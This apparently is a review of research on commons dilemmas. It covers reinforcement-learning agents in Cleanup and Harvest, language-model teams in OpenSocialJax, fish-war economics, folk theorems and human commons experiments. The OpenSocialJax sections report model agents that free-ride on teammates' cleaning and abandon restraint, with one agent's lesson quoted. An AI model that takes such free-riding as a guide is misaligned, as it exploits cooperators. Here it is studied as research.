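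The apples that cleaning produces also grow away from the river. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* describes a version in which the river and the orchard lie on opposite sides of a 20-by-25-square map. The 2018 agents saw a window of 15 by 15 squares. On a map of that size, an agent cleaning at the far end of the river couldn't see whether any apples had grown.

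Most of the benefit also goes to other players. If an agent cleans for a while and then finds ten apples in the orchard, the apples may have grown because of its own cleaning or another player's. If it finds none, other players may have eaten the apples that grew. Working out which earlier actions led to a reward is a general problem that machine learning researchers call credit assignment.

Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method. One part of each agent, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The other part, the actor, chooses actions. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward than the critic estimated. In Cleanup, this comparison is a poor measure of the value of cleaning, because the reward comes late and depends heavily on four other agents, which are also learning. Groups of these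 agents failed to reach good outcomes in either Cleanup or Harvest.

### Agents that dislike being ahead

Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents wanted. They started from a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999, in which a person's satisfaction depends on how their payoff compares with other people's:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

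The first sum covers players who are doing better than player i, and the second covers those who are doing worse. A high α therefore makes a player averse to being behind, and a high β makes it averse to being ahead.

In a game of many steps, players eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Suppose 97.5% of each total carries over to the next step. An agent that eats one apple every five steps then has a running total of about 8. If three agents harvest at this rate and two only clean, then with β = 0.05 each harvester loses

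0.05/4 × (8 + 8) = 0.2 points per step

which is as much as it gains from its apples. If a harvester stops eating and goes to clean, the penalty halves within about 27 steps, long before the change in the river would have made itself felt.

Groups of five agents averse to being ahead solved the problem. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total return was high. But the group needed many such agents. Hughes and colleagues call them quite exploitable, because a selfish agent in the same group can eat without incurring the penalty for being ahead.

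Their analysis of short-term payoffs gives another reason why numbers matter. Suppose cooperating pays c now, defecting pays d, and w is the weight on being ahead. In a large group of N players of whom x cooperate, a defector is ahead only of the cooperators, so its adjusted payoff is

d − w(d − c)x/N

With w = 2, cooperating is better once more than half the group cooperates. With few cooperators, a defector is ahead of hardly anyone, so the penalty is too small to change its behaviour. Hughes and colleagues argue that what agents learn first in Cleanup produces several cooperators, so the penalty could be large enough to influence defectors. This is plausible because no agent can score in Cleanup until someone has cleaned.

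Agents averse to falling behind didn't help in Cleanup, although a single one could protect the orchard in Harvest by fining the others. An agent fined while picking can learn to stop, which is what it should do in Harvest. But in Cleanup it should go to the river and clean, and a fine in the orchard doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by delivering the same added penalty late, and the benefit disappeared. A player who knew the rules and planned ahead would hardly care about a short delay, because the penalties would still add up to nearly the same amount. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the penalty had worked partly by reaching agents soon after the behavior that caused it.

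The experiment is weaker evidence about why the ordinary agents failed. A late penalty can teach the wrong lesson, because an agent may have gone to the river by the time it is penalised for harvesting, and would then learn to avoid cleaning. The experiment shows that a badly timed signal doesn't help, but not how much of the original failure came from timing and how much from the temptation to let others work.

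Results from *SocialJax* suggest that both contributed. Selfish agents there had an average return of zero. When each agent valued another agent's point a quarter as much as its own, the return rose to 1,260, so a modest change in incentives was enough to get the work done. When agents valued each other's points half as much as their own, they earned nearly twice as much as with a fully common reward, although only the common reward aligned their incentives perfectly. Guo and colleagues suggest that pooling everyone's rewards makes credit assignment harder. Selfish agents cleaned 9 river tiles, compared with 107 for agents with half-shared rewards and 110 for those with a common reward, so more cleaning doesn't explain why half-shared rewards did so much better than a common reward. Agents with half-shared rewards may have timed their cleaning better or been better at collecting apples.

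### Too few cleaners or too many

A group can also do badly by cleaning too much. Gallego, who had language models write programs for a ten-player Cleanup as in the Gathering experiment, points out that total reward first rises and then falls as more players clean. A low score can therefore mean that either too few or too many players are cleaning, which require opposite corrections.

The other measures of group outcomes help distinguish having too few cleaners from having too many. With too few, the apples run out early and sustainability is low. With too many, sustainability is fine but equality is low, because the cleaners give up reward while the harvesters collect apples. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs earned the group 1.79 points per step when the model received only the average reward, and 2.75 when it also received the other measures. The programs written with the additional measures changed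 the number of cleaners as pollution rose and fell, while the others assigned fixed roles. The ranges across runs overlapped, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In this version every cleaning shot subtracts 1 point, as in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which also uses ten players. A group that cleans and never eats scores zero in the 2018 game but far below zero here. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first attempts, before any feedback, averaged −1.01 points per step. A program that never cleaned and always walked to the nearest apple scored 0.10, mostly from apples it ate in the first few dozen steps, so the orchard can't be empty at the start.

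Deducting a point for each cleaning shot also makes defecting better than cleaning from the first step of an episode. Without the deduction, cleaning and idling are tied at the start, which complicates the definition of an intertemporal dilemma.

### Language models and hidden rules

The 2018 agents had to learn by trial and error that cleaning makes apples grow, whereas language models can read it in their instructions. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues published *OpenSocialJax*, which contains two games, OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest. Both explain the basic dilemma to the players but hide many of the details.

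In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Agents must turn dark waste into medium and medium into light before they can clear it. Each of these jobs needs a tool, which an agent makes by picking up two base tools in the right order. Four base tools give 16 ordered pairs, but only seven produce a working tool. Five of these tools each clear light waste of a different colour, one lightens medium waste, and one lightens dark waste. There are 57,657,600 ways to assign the seven effects to the pairs.

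In OpenHarvest, apples of five colours pass through three stages of ripeness and then rot. The stage at which an agent eats an apple determines the agent's reward and how quickly the apple grows back. These rules differ by colour, which allows 60,466,176 sets of rules. For some colours, the stage with the highest reward also leads to the slowest regrowth. As in Harvest, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, but a rotted apple grows back even if there are none.

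Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map and hidden rules stay the same across trials, but a trial can begin with either a dirty river or a full orchard. Agents can't talk to one another, and each sees only its own score and an 11-by-11 window of squares. The software records what each agent has discovered about the rules. Each agent also writes its own notes, which it condenses into a list of lessons after every trial.

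Guo and colleagues tested eight language models, each in a team of five copies of the same model. Each team played three episodes of each game, and each episode had its own map and rules, so every result is based on three of the many millions of possible configurations.

In the first trial of OpenCleanup, most teams spent between a fifth and a third of their steps testing tools. They tested far less after that, and by the end of the second trial they had learned nearly all the recipes they would ever know. Claude Opus 5.5's teams ate their first apple at step 157 in the first trial and at step 47 on average in the later ones. In the later trials, GPT-6-Sol's teams cleared their first cell sooner, at step 11 rather than 16, but didn't eat an apple until step 74. By step 50 they had cleared or lightened only 18 cells, compared with 37 for Claude's teams.

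### Specialists and free riders

Most teams earned more in the second trial than in the first, but several then declined as fewer agents cleaned. Guo and colleagues measured this with the effective number of cleaners,

1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste cells that the team cleared. If all five agents clear equal shares, the result is 5. If two clear half each, it is 2. If one clears 80% and the other four 5% each, it is about 1.5, although all five did some cleaning.

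The number fell across trials for nearly every model. A fall can be harmless, because a team may do best if two agents specialise in cleaning while three harvest. Guo and colleagues also looked at the total waste the team cleared, to separate specialisation from free-riding. Suppose five agents each clear 20 cells in one trial, for a total of 100. If two agents clear 50 each in a later trial, the total is the same and the team has divided the work differently. If those two clear only 20 each, the total drops to 40 because the other three have stopped contributing and nobody has replaced them.

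Between the second and fifth trials, the teams developed as follows:

| Team | Total cleaning | Return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | stayed high | held or rose | specialisation |
| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | fell | fell | free-riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | fell slightly | fell | unclear |

The eighth model, Qwen3.5-4B, cleaned more over time and spread the work more widely, apparently because it was still learning the recipes.

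The work could be divided very unevenly. In the second trial of one GPT-6-Luna team, one agent ate 39 apples without firing a shot or entering the river, while another spent 114 steps in or beside the river, cleared 49 cells and ate nothing. One agent's lesson for the next trial was "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting", although the instructions had told every agent that cleaning helps everyone. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents who see only their own apples credit a good trial to their harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made it possible. If so, credit assignment can go wrong even for players who know how the river works.

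The measure counts only the cells that agents clear completely, so it misses the work of agents who only lighten waste. In one of GPT-6-Sol's teams, an agent noted that C was lightening dark waste, E was lightening medium waste and D was clearing what remained. If these were the only agents working, the effective number of cleaners would be 1, even though cleaning the river took all three. Some of the measured concentration could therefore come from agents dividing the work in this way. Counting every successful shot, including those that only lighten waste, would fix the problem.

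### The orchard that every team emptied

No team in OpenHarvest kept its orchard alive for a whole trial. Most teams stripped theirs early every time and didn't improve with experience. Claude Opus 5.5's teams kept theirs going much longer because they waited for apples to regrow. After its first trial, one Claude agent wrote that it should never take the last three apples of a patch. The Claude teams' orchards lasted longest in the second trial, but from the third trial on, almost all of the agents concluded that restraint didn't benefit them, because their teammates, which were copies of the same model, took the apples they had left.

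Claude's teams also earned the most, at 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. Restraint explains only part of this lead. Claude's agents ate about 16 apples each and the others about 14, estimated by dividing each return by the average points per apple. Claude's agents also got more from each apple, 0.84 points compared with 0.61 to 0.73, because they ate 72% of their apples at the most valuable stage. The other models knew a similar share of the payoffs but often ate too early. Waiting for an apple to reach its best stage also leaves it unpicked for longer, which helps nearby apples regrow, so the two advantages are partly connected.

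### One cooperator among four others

Guo and colleagues then put Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6-Sol in the same game. In OpenCleanup, Claude's agent did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Claude's agent earned far less than it had when it played with copies of itself, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most.

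In OpenHarvest, the mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as the weaker teams had. Claude's agent soon gave up on restraint, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and its return fell to the level of the rest. In another episode, it wrote that zapping the worst offender once or twice hadn't stopped that agent. A zapped agent loses 12 steps and the time it takes to walk back, but no points.

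The two results differ because other players can undo an agent's restraint but not its cleaning. Anyone can eat an apple that an agent leaves on the tree, but nobody can put back the waste it clears, and new waste appears no faster than before. A single agent can therefore make up for several idle players if it cleans fast enough, but it can't make up for four greedy ones by holding back.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good at a cost to itself, but both parts of this claim need qualifying. Claude's agent didn't always work alone. In one episode it noted that three of the other agents were lightening waste and that one of them sometimes cleared it too, and it chose to finish clearing the light waste itself. The measured shares count only finished cells, so they exaggerate its part in the work.

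Whether cleaning left Claude's agent worse off depends on the comparison. The agent did worse than it had with four copies of itself, but it couldn't choose the other players. To judge its incentive to clean, we would need to know how much it would have earned with the same players if it had stopped, and the experiment didn't test that. If the river would have filled with waste, cleaning was in the agent's own interest, even though others gained more from it.

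### Roles set by a prompt

The Schelling diagrams for the two games are relevant to this question. To draw them, Guo and colleagues used only GPT-6-Luna and instructed each agent to act as a cooperator or a defector. The instructions described cooperators as caring more about the group's total than about their own score, and defectors as caring only about their own score. The researchers ran teams with zero to five cooperators, again with three episodes for each mix.

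The curves for OpenCleanup show greed without fear. An agent earned more by defecting when it was among four cooperators, but more by cooperating when it was among four defectors, because apples grow only if someone cleans. Chicken has the same pattern, as does the irrigation channel, where a farmer cleans if nobody else will. This suggests that an agent surrounded by free riders can have a selfish reason to keep cleaning, as Claude's agent did in the mixed team.

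In OpenHarvest, an agent got more reward by defecting, or giving up restraint, however many of the others cooperated. The diagram therefore shows both greed and fear, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Harvest maps in *SocialJax* had shown fear without greed, possibly because the selfish agents had never practised exploiting a cooperative group. A language model told to pursue its own interest doesn't need that practice, which may be why greed appears here. The hidden rules and the ripening apples could also explain the difference.

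The prompts affect the curves independently of the games. Cooperators were told to be willing to give up some of their own apples, so they may earn less simply because they step aside for others. This widens the gap between the curves and could create some of the greed in both games. In OpenCleanup, the same instruction put the lone cooperator at a disadvantage, yet it still came out ahead. Defectors were free to clean if they thought it would benefit them, which should have raised the return of an all-defector team and made fear more likely to appear. The absence of fear is therefore the more reliable result, although it still rests on one model and three episodes per mix. Another way to set the roles would be to remove some agents' ability to clean, as Hughes and colleagues did in 2018, and give every agent the same instructions.

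## A shared fishery: what time does to equilibria

Harvest and Cleanup are too complicated to solve exactly, but economists have long studied simpler commons whose equilibria they can calculate. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) solved a model in which two countries fish the same stock year after year.

### The fish war

Each year, both countries decide at the same time how much to catch. If the stock is x and they catch c₁ and c₂, next year's stock is

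(x − c₁ − c₂)ᵃ

where a is between 0 and 1. Stocks are measured so that an unfished population settles at 1. With a = 0.5, leaving 0.25 in the sea gives 0.5 next year, while leaving 0.64 gives only 0.8, so a small population grows faster in proportion to its size.

A country's payoff each year is the logarithm of its catch, so a 1% larger catch adds the same amount to the payoff whether the catch is big or small. The country discounts later payoffs by a factor b per year (called γ in the earlier games).

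These assumptions make the game easy to solve. Suppose the stock is 1% larger this year and everyone goes on taking the same shares of it. This year's catch is then 1% larger, next year's is about a% larger, the following year's about a²%, and so on. The discounted gain, counted in units of a 1% larger catch today, is

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab)

and the part that arrives after this year is ab/(1 − ab). A planner who manages the whole fishery and catches a share s therefore maximises

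log s + (ab/(1 − ab)) × log(1 − s)

The best share is s = 1 − ab. The planner splits this catch equally between the countries.

Now suppose the countries act separately, and one of them takes a share h of the stock. The other faces the planner's problem with only 1 − h to divide between its own catch and the sea, so it takes (1 − ab)(1 − h). In equilibrium both take the same share, which gives h = (1 − ab)/(2 − ab). Together they take

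2(1 − ab)/(2 − ab)

At ab = 0.5, the planner catches 50% of the stock each year. The rivals catch a third each, or 67%.

Rivals harvest a larger share of the stock than a planner would, but this gives them more fish only at first. With a = 5/9 and b = 0.9, the planner's stock settles at 0.42 and yields 0.21 a year. Rivals who start from that stock catch more than the planner for two years and less in every later year, as their stock falls toward 0.25 and its annual yield toward 0.17.

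The fish war is also a sequential social dilemma in the 2017 sense, if taking 25% every year counts as cooperation and taking a third counts as defection. At ab = 0.5, a country's return rises with its own share multiplied by the share that both leave in the sea:

| | Other takes 25% | Other takes 33% |
|---|---|---|
| **Take 25%** | R: 0.125 | S: 0.104 |
| **Take 33%** | T: 0.139 | P: 0.111 |

The returns are logarithms of these products, apart from a constant and a scale factor. They satisfy all four conditions, with both greed and fear, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

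Overfishing gets worse as more countries share the stock. At ab = 0.5, n countries together take n/(n + 1) of the stock, which is 75% for three countries and 91% for ten. *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty* (Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman, 2007) proves that adding a player raises the total share in every game of this type that has a single equilibrium in which all players take the same fixed share. The proof also covers stocks that grow at random rates.

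### Reacting to the stock

In Levhari and Mirman's equilibrium, each country responds to the current stock but not to the other's past actions. Game theorists call this a Markov equilibrium. Amir and Nannerup (2006) asked in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* what would happen if the countries knew less or remembered more.

In the first version of the model, each country commits at the start to its catches for every future year and cannot revise them. The equilibrium is then exactly the planner's solution, although each country still cares only about its own catch.

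This is because a country that leaves a fish in the sea can now keep the benefit. Take ab = 0.5 again, and suppose the rival catches a quarter of whatever stock it finds, as the planner would want. The best reply is to take 37.5%, partly because the rival will catch a quarter of any extra fish the country leaves to breed. If the rival has instead committed to the tonnages that this rule would have produced in the planner's fishery, it won't catch more when the stock is larger, so the best reply falls to 25%. The two cases differ only in how the rival responds to a change in the stock.

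The difference can decide whether a fishery survives. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows by a constant factor each year. Suppose it multiplies by 1.2 and b = 0.9. Countries that commit in advance take 10% a year between them, and the stock grows by 8% a year. Countries that react to the stock take 18%, and it shrinks by about 2% a year until almost nothing is left. This happens whenever the growth factor lies between about 1.11 and 1.22. (The paper prints the two limits in the wrong order.)

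Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could make fleets submit multi-year catch plans and stick to them. They expect this to need less policing than quotas because no fleet could gain by breaking its plan alone. But they assume that fish stocks grow predictably and that one fleet's catch doesn't affect another's income in the same year, for example by lowering the price of fish. A plan fixed in tonnes is also dangerous after a bad breeding season, because the fleets take the same amount from a smaller stock.

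Countries that remember past catches can use threats. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, analysed agreements in which both countries fish sparingly until one takes too much, after which both return permanently to the fish war. With a = 5/9, this threat can sustain the planner's solution if b is at least about 0.55. At lower values of b, the extra catch today is worth more than the larger stock later. Cave also found that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation threats can support.

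More information therefore doesn't always improve the outcome. The countries do best when they commit without seeing how the stock develops, and worst when they respond only to its current size. If they also remember past catches, they can do better than in the fish war, and at best they match the planner.

### When the resource does the punishing

Changes in the stock encourage overfishing in the fish war, but they can also discourage it, as a smaller example shows. Two players share a resource, and each round they either restrain themselves or grab. The payoffs per round are R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1, but any grab destroys the resource, so both players get nothing from the next round on.

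Compare the policy of always restraining with that of always grabbing. Two restrained players get 3 a round forever, for a return of 3/(1 − b). All the other returns come from a single round:

| Discount factor b | R | S | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | boundary |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Stag Hunt |

When the discount factor b is below 0.4, a player gains by grabbing while their partner is restrained. Above 0.4, that temptation is gone because grabbing loses too much future income. Fear remains at every discount factor, since a player whose partner is about to grab does better to grab as well, but it matters less as players become more patient. At b = 0.9, restraint is worthwhile if the partner has more than a 1 in 26 chance of showing restraint.

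If the resource were indestructible, the players would simply repeat the same matrix game. Every return would be the payoff per round divided by 1 − b, so the same two policies would form a Prisoner's Dilemma however patient the players were. To cooperate, they would need a policy that responds to the past. The simplest is to restrain until the other player grabs and then to grab forever. Grabbing from a partner who follows this policy earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, so restraint is at least as good when

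3/(1 − b) ≥ 5 + b/(1 − b)

which holds from b = 0.5 upward.

The risk of ruining the resource deters grabbing in the same way as the threat of permanent retaliation. If a ruined resource still yielded 1 per player each round, the temptation to grab would disappear at 0.5, exactly as it does with permanent retaliation. It disappears earlier, at 0.4, because a ruined resource yields nothing. Players don't have to remember who grabbed or carry out a threat that hurts themselves. But ruin punishes the player who did nothing wrong just as much, and it can't be reversed after an accident.

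A temporary collapse can have the same effect. Suppose any grab closes the resource for just one round, in which both players get 0. A player who grabs while the other shows restraint gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, before the resource reopens. Restraint is at least as good if 3 + 3b ≥ 5, which means b ≥ 2/3.

The fish war lacks this deterrent because taking slightly too much brings no sharp penalty. A country that does so reduces the future stock a little, and its rival bears some of the loss. In the two-state example, a player that grabs at all loses its entire future income from the resource.

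### What patient players can sustain

The retaliation in the repeated game is an instance of a general result, called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Any average payoffs per round that the players could produce together are possible in equilibrium, as long as the players are patient enough and each gets more than the others could hold it down to.

In the repeated game with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, a player can always secure 1 by grabbing. Patient players can therefore sustain mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3. They can also sustain an arrangement in which one player grabs every fourth round while the other always restrains. The player who grabs averages 3.5 and the other averages 2.25. The other player accepts this because refusing would lead to mutual grabbing, which gives each of them only 1.

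A Markov game is harder to handle because a player who breaks an agreement may also change the state. A country that overfishes gets more fish today and leaves fewer for its partner to take in retaliation. In *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, Dutta (1995) notes that players have many more ways to deviate in such games, but proves that a folk theorem still holds under certain conditions.

One condition is that the starting state does not affect which long-run average payoffs the players can reach, or the long-run average that each player can guarantee itself. Otherwise, a player might be able to move the game into a state where the promised rewards or punishments are no longer possible.

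The set of possible payoffs must also have full dimension, which roughly means that the group can make one player better or worse off without doing the same to everyone else. If all payoffs rose and fell together, punishing a defector would hurt the punishers equally. The group must also be able to reward players who lower their own payoffs by punishing, or they may prefer to leave the defector unpunished.

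Irreversible depletion violates Dutta's condition about starting states. In the two-state example, players who start with a healthy resource can average 3 a round, while those who start with a ruined one can only get 0. The example also lacks full dimension, because both players average the same amount in the long run. As the calculation showed, restraint can still be an equilibrium, since Dutta's conditions are sufficient for cooperation but not necessary.

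The version that closes for one round meets all the conditions. A player who starts with a closed resource loses one round, which doesn't change a long-run average, and the players can share the gains unequally by letting only one of them grab. The fish war comes close to meeting the condition on starting states, because differences in stock fade. With a = 5/9 and the same shares caught each year, a stock that starts half as large as another is only about 4% smaller after five years. But a stock with no fish left never recovers. Neither does a stripped orchard in Harvest, though a dirty river in Cleanup can.

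Players must also be able to detect defection. Two countries may both see the total catch, or only next year's stock, and a poor breeding season can look like cheating. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) extends Dutta's result to players who all see the same imperfect signal of what others did. The games it covers are irreducible, meaning no single player can stop the game from moving between all its states, so the other players can make sure today's state has little effect on the distant future.

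The state can be a useful signal. If heavy fishing makes a low stock more likely, next year's stock carries information about this year's catches. In some games, a folk theorem holds even if the players observe only the state.

These theorems assume a kind of patience that can be unrealistic when a resource changes slowly. Dutta, Fudenberg and Yamamoto, and Hörner and colleagues in 2011, let the discount factor per round approach 1 while the state keeps changing at the same rate per round, so any one state lasts only a small part of the time that players care about. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, instead shorten the rounds and keep fixed both how quickly the state changes in real time and how much players discount a year's delay.

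Pęski and Wiseman's version fits a fishery where countries start checking catches every week rather than every year. The countries can respond to cheating sooner, but the fish breed no faster, so a collapse that takes ten years to repair still costs ten years of income. Pęski and Wiseman prove a folk theorem for this case too. The payoffs that players can sustain depend on the present state, because it may last for much of the time they care about.

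### What patience does not settle

A folk theorem shows that cooperative equilibria exist, along with many others. Mutual grabbing in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game at any discount factor, and the unequal arrangement is also one if the players are patient enough. Making players more patient usually adds equilibria, so the theorem doesn't determine which one a particular group will reach.

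The theorems also assume that the game has no known last round. Suppose two players share the destructible resource for 1,000 rounds, without discounting. Always restraining earns 3,000 against a partner who does the same, and always grabbing earns 5, so the table looks like a very safe Stag Hunt. But a player can do better by restraining for 999 rounds and grabbing in the last, because destroying the resource then forfeits no future rewards.

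Both players therefore grab in round 1,000 and get 1 each. In round 999, restraint is worth at most 3 now and 1 later, while grabbing from a restrained partner is worth 5. So they grab in that round too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. In the only equilibrium, both players grab in the first round and ruin the resource.

The available policies therefore matter especially when an episode has a fixed length. An agent that sees only the map and can't tell how many steps remain can't wait until the end to defect. If the agent can see a clock or work out the time from the state, the table of two simple policies may be badly misleading.

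In other games, cooperation can survive a long but known horizon. *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon* (Marlats, 2015) adds an assumption to Dutta's conditions. As the horizon grows, equilibria must be able to support one set of payoffs in every state and, for each player, another set that leaves that player worse off. The group can then reward cooperation with a good ending and punish a defector with a bad one. This is impossible in the two-state example, which has only one equilibrium however many rounds remain.

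The theorems also don't describe how learners could find a cooperative equilibrium. In the Coin Game, researchers had to assemble tit-for-tat policies from separately trained parts, and learners in Wolfpack defected more when they were more patient.

Evolutionary models offer one possible route to an equilibrium, because strategies that earn more spread without anyone having to calculate it. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) had players move to a more valuable game when they cooperated and to a less valuable one when they defected. This feedback could greatly increase cooperation. Players cooperated less when they met repeatedly in a constant environment or only once in a changing one. The result suggests that responsive partners and a responsive environment together support cooperation better than either does alone, at least when strategies spread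 this way.

### A shrinking endowment in the laboratory

In *Sustainability as a dynamic game*, published in 2025, Buechel, Dubois and colleagues tested some of these ideas with 282 people recruited online, who each played the same game six times. Every player starts a game with an endowment of 100 points. In each round, players keep part of their endowment as earnings and put the rest into a common account. Points in the account don't count as earnings, but future endowments depend on them.

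In the main version, groups of four must contribute half of their combined endowment to keep it from shrinking. If they contribute an average of 40 points instead of 50, the next endowment is 80. Later contributions can prevent further losses but can't restore lost points. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.65, which acts as the discount factor.

Suppose everyone contributes 50 and one player considers keeping one extra point. Everyone's next endowment falls by half a point. The player would have kept half of that in each future round, and there are 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 such rounds on average. Keeping the point therefore costs the player

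0.5 × 0.5 × 1.86 = 0.46 points

which is less than the point gained. The four players together lose 1.86 points, so the group does best if everyone contributes 50, while contributing nothing is the only Markov equilibrium in which all four behave alike. It stops being the only one when the continuation probability reaches 0.8.

Buechel and colleagues compared this version with two others. One lowers the required contribution to a quarter of the endowment, which makes both full cooperation and contributing nothing equilibria. In the other, a single player faces the original requirement alone and bears the whole cost of falling short. Over the first five rounds, people behaved as follows:

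| Version | Own cost of keeping one more point | Contributed close to the required share | Met the requirement | Kept the endowment intact for five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, half required | 0.46 | 24% | 37% | 11% |
| Four players, a quarter required | 1.39 | 32% | 62% | 22% |
| One player, half required | 1.86 | 48% | 67% | 34% |

As the theory predicts, people cooperated more where the incentive was stronger, and the large gap between four players and one shows that the conflict of interest substantially reduced cooperation. Lowering the requirement also helped, but part of the improvement in meeting it is automatic, because a contribution of 30% meets a requirement of a quarter but not one of a half. The share of people who contributed close to the required amount rose by only about eight percentage points, and the difference was clear only in later rounds.

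The theory did much worse at predicting what people did. In the main version, the equilibrium was to contribute close to nothing, but players did this only 12% of the time. With repetition, they chose both the equilibrium and full cooperation more often, and their earnings didn't rise. Real players can therefore cooperate for a while even where a Markov equilibrium rules it out.

Not every collapse is due to a social dilemma. The single players had nobody to exploit or fear, but about two thirds of them still let their endowment shrink within five rounds. Some groups of four probably also failed because players misjudged what the future was worth or how much they needed to contribute.

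People who scored higher on agreeableness contributed somewhat more in the main version, but not when they played alone. People who did better on a reasoning test cooperated more often, especially with the lower requirement, where players had to find the better of two equilibria. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that concern for others helps people resist temptation and reasoning ability helps them coordinate.

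The experiment can't show whether people used threats, because the Markov equilibria leave them out. If all four players threatened to contribute nothing from the first defection onwards, each would expect to earn 50/0.35, or about 143 points, from full cooperation. A player who contributes nothing at the start gets 100 points at once and faces an endowment of 75 next round, for an expected total of 100 + 0.65 × 75, or about 149. The threat is therefore not quite enough to deter defection at a continuation probability of 0.65, but it would be from two thirds upwards. If the main version were run at 0.7, the threat would work, and contributing nothing would still be the only symmetric Markov equilibrium. A sharp rise in cooperation there would suggest that people were responding to one another's past behaviour as well as to the endowment.

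## People in real-time commons experiments

In the shrinking-endowment experiment, each person chose one number per round. Harvest is based on laboratory experiments that look more like video games, in which people move figures around a shared screen and earn money by collecting tokens that grow back. Researchers have also had people play a version of Cleanup similar enough to the agents' game to allow a comparison.

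### Five people and a field of tokens

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) put groups of five on a grid of 29 by 29 cells. At the start of each period, 210 of the 841 cells held a token worth 2 cents. Participants moved with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to collect the token beneath them. Each group played six four-minute periods.

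Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, gives the regrowth rule. Every second, an empty cell produces a token with probability

0.01 × n/8

where n is how many of its eight neighbouring cells hold a token. A cell surrounded by tokens has a 1% chance per second, and a cell with no tokens around it has none. As in Harvest, nothing grows back once the screen is empty.

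A group that clears the screen by the end of the period collects the initial 210 tokens plus any that have grown. If tokens are evenly scattered and fill a share d of the cells, about 8.4 × d(1 − d) new ones appear per second. This rate is about 1.6 at the start, when a quarter of the cells are full, and peaks at about 2.1, when half are full. If nobody collected any, the initial 210 tokens would grow to about 320 after one minute and 440 after two.

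Janssen, Holahan and colleagues estimate that a group can collect at most 665 tokens on average, by keeping the screen half full for most of the period and clearing it just before the end. If everyone grabs tokens as fast as they can, the group gets little more than 210.

Groups that started without any way to talk or to fine each other emptied the screen within about 90 seconds and had nothing to collect for the rest of the period. With practice, they emptied it even faster in the second and third periods, just as the agents in Harvest did worse once they learned to pick apples efficiently.

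### Talk and fines

The 2010 experiment had 33 groups. Every group played three periods without chat or fines, and three with text chat before each period, fines during it, or both. Some groups played the periods without chat or fines first, and others played them last. To fine someone, a participant gave up one token, and the target lost two.

Janssen, Holahan and colleagues fitted a regression to the tokens that groups collected in each period, before subtracting fines. The baseline was 298 tokens, and the main effects were:

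| Condition | Change in tokens collected |
|---|---|
| Talk before the current period | +92 |
| Fines in the current period | +4, statistically no different from zero |
| Talk in the first three periods | +121 |
| Fines in the first three periods | −32 |
| Each successive period with neither | −10 |
| Each successive period with talk only | +17 |

Participants used the chat to agree on when and where to harvest. Groups often agreed that nobody would collect tokens for a set time. By the rough calculation above, waiting one minute adds about 110 tokens, so even a crude agreement could produce a gain of 92. The agreements were not binding, but groups that had chatted in the first half earned about as much after the chat ended as before.

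Fines didn't help when participants couldn't talk, because they didn't change behaviour. Fined participants slowed down if the group could talk, but otherwise they carried on like everyone else. The direct loss from fines was small. Participants imposed about three per period, and each destroyed three tokens in all, which adds up to about nine tokens out of roughly 300.

Janssen, Holahan and colleagues suggest that an unexplained fine is hard to interpret in a game like this, because the target can't tell whether the offence was harvesting too fast, in the wrong place or too much. Fines had raised the total harvest in earlier commons experiments, where people made one harvesting decision per round and a fine could hardly mean anything except that they had taken too much.

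Fear of retaliation also kept people from fining others, according to a survey after the experiment. Participants who were fined responded with a fine of their own 13% of the time without communication and 9% of the time with it.

The fines were also small. A participant who collected 60 tokens in a period lost about 3% of them to a fine, whereas a fined agent in the 2018 version of Harvest loses 50 apples' worth of points. The experiment therefore shows that small, unexplained fines don't protect a commons, and larger ones might work better.

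Groups earned significantly less after fines became available in the fourth period than they had before. Some of the drop may have had another cause, because earnings were already falling in periods with neither talk nor fines, and no group played all six periods that way for comparison. The evidence that fines brought no benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

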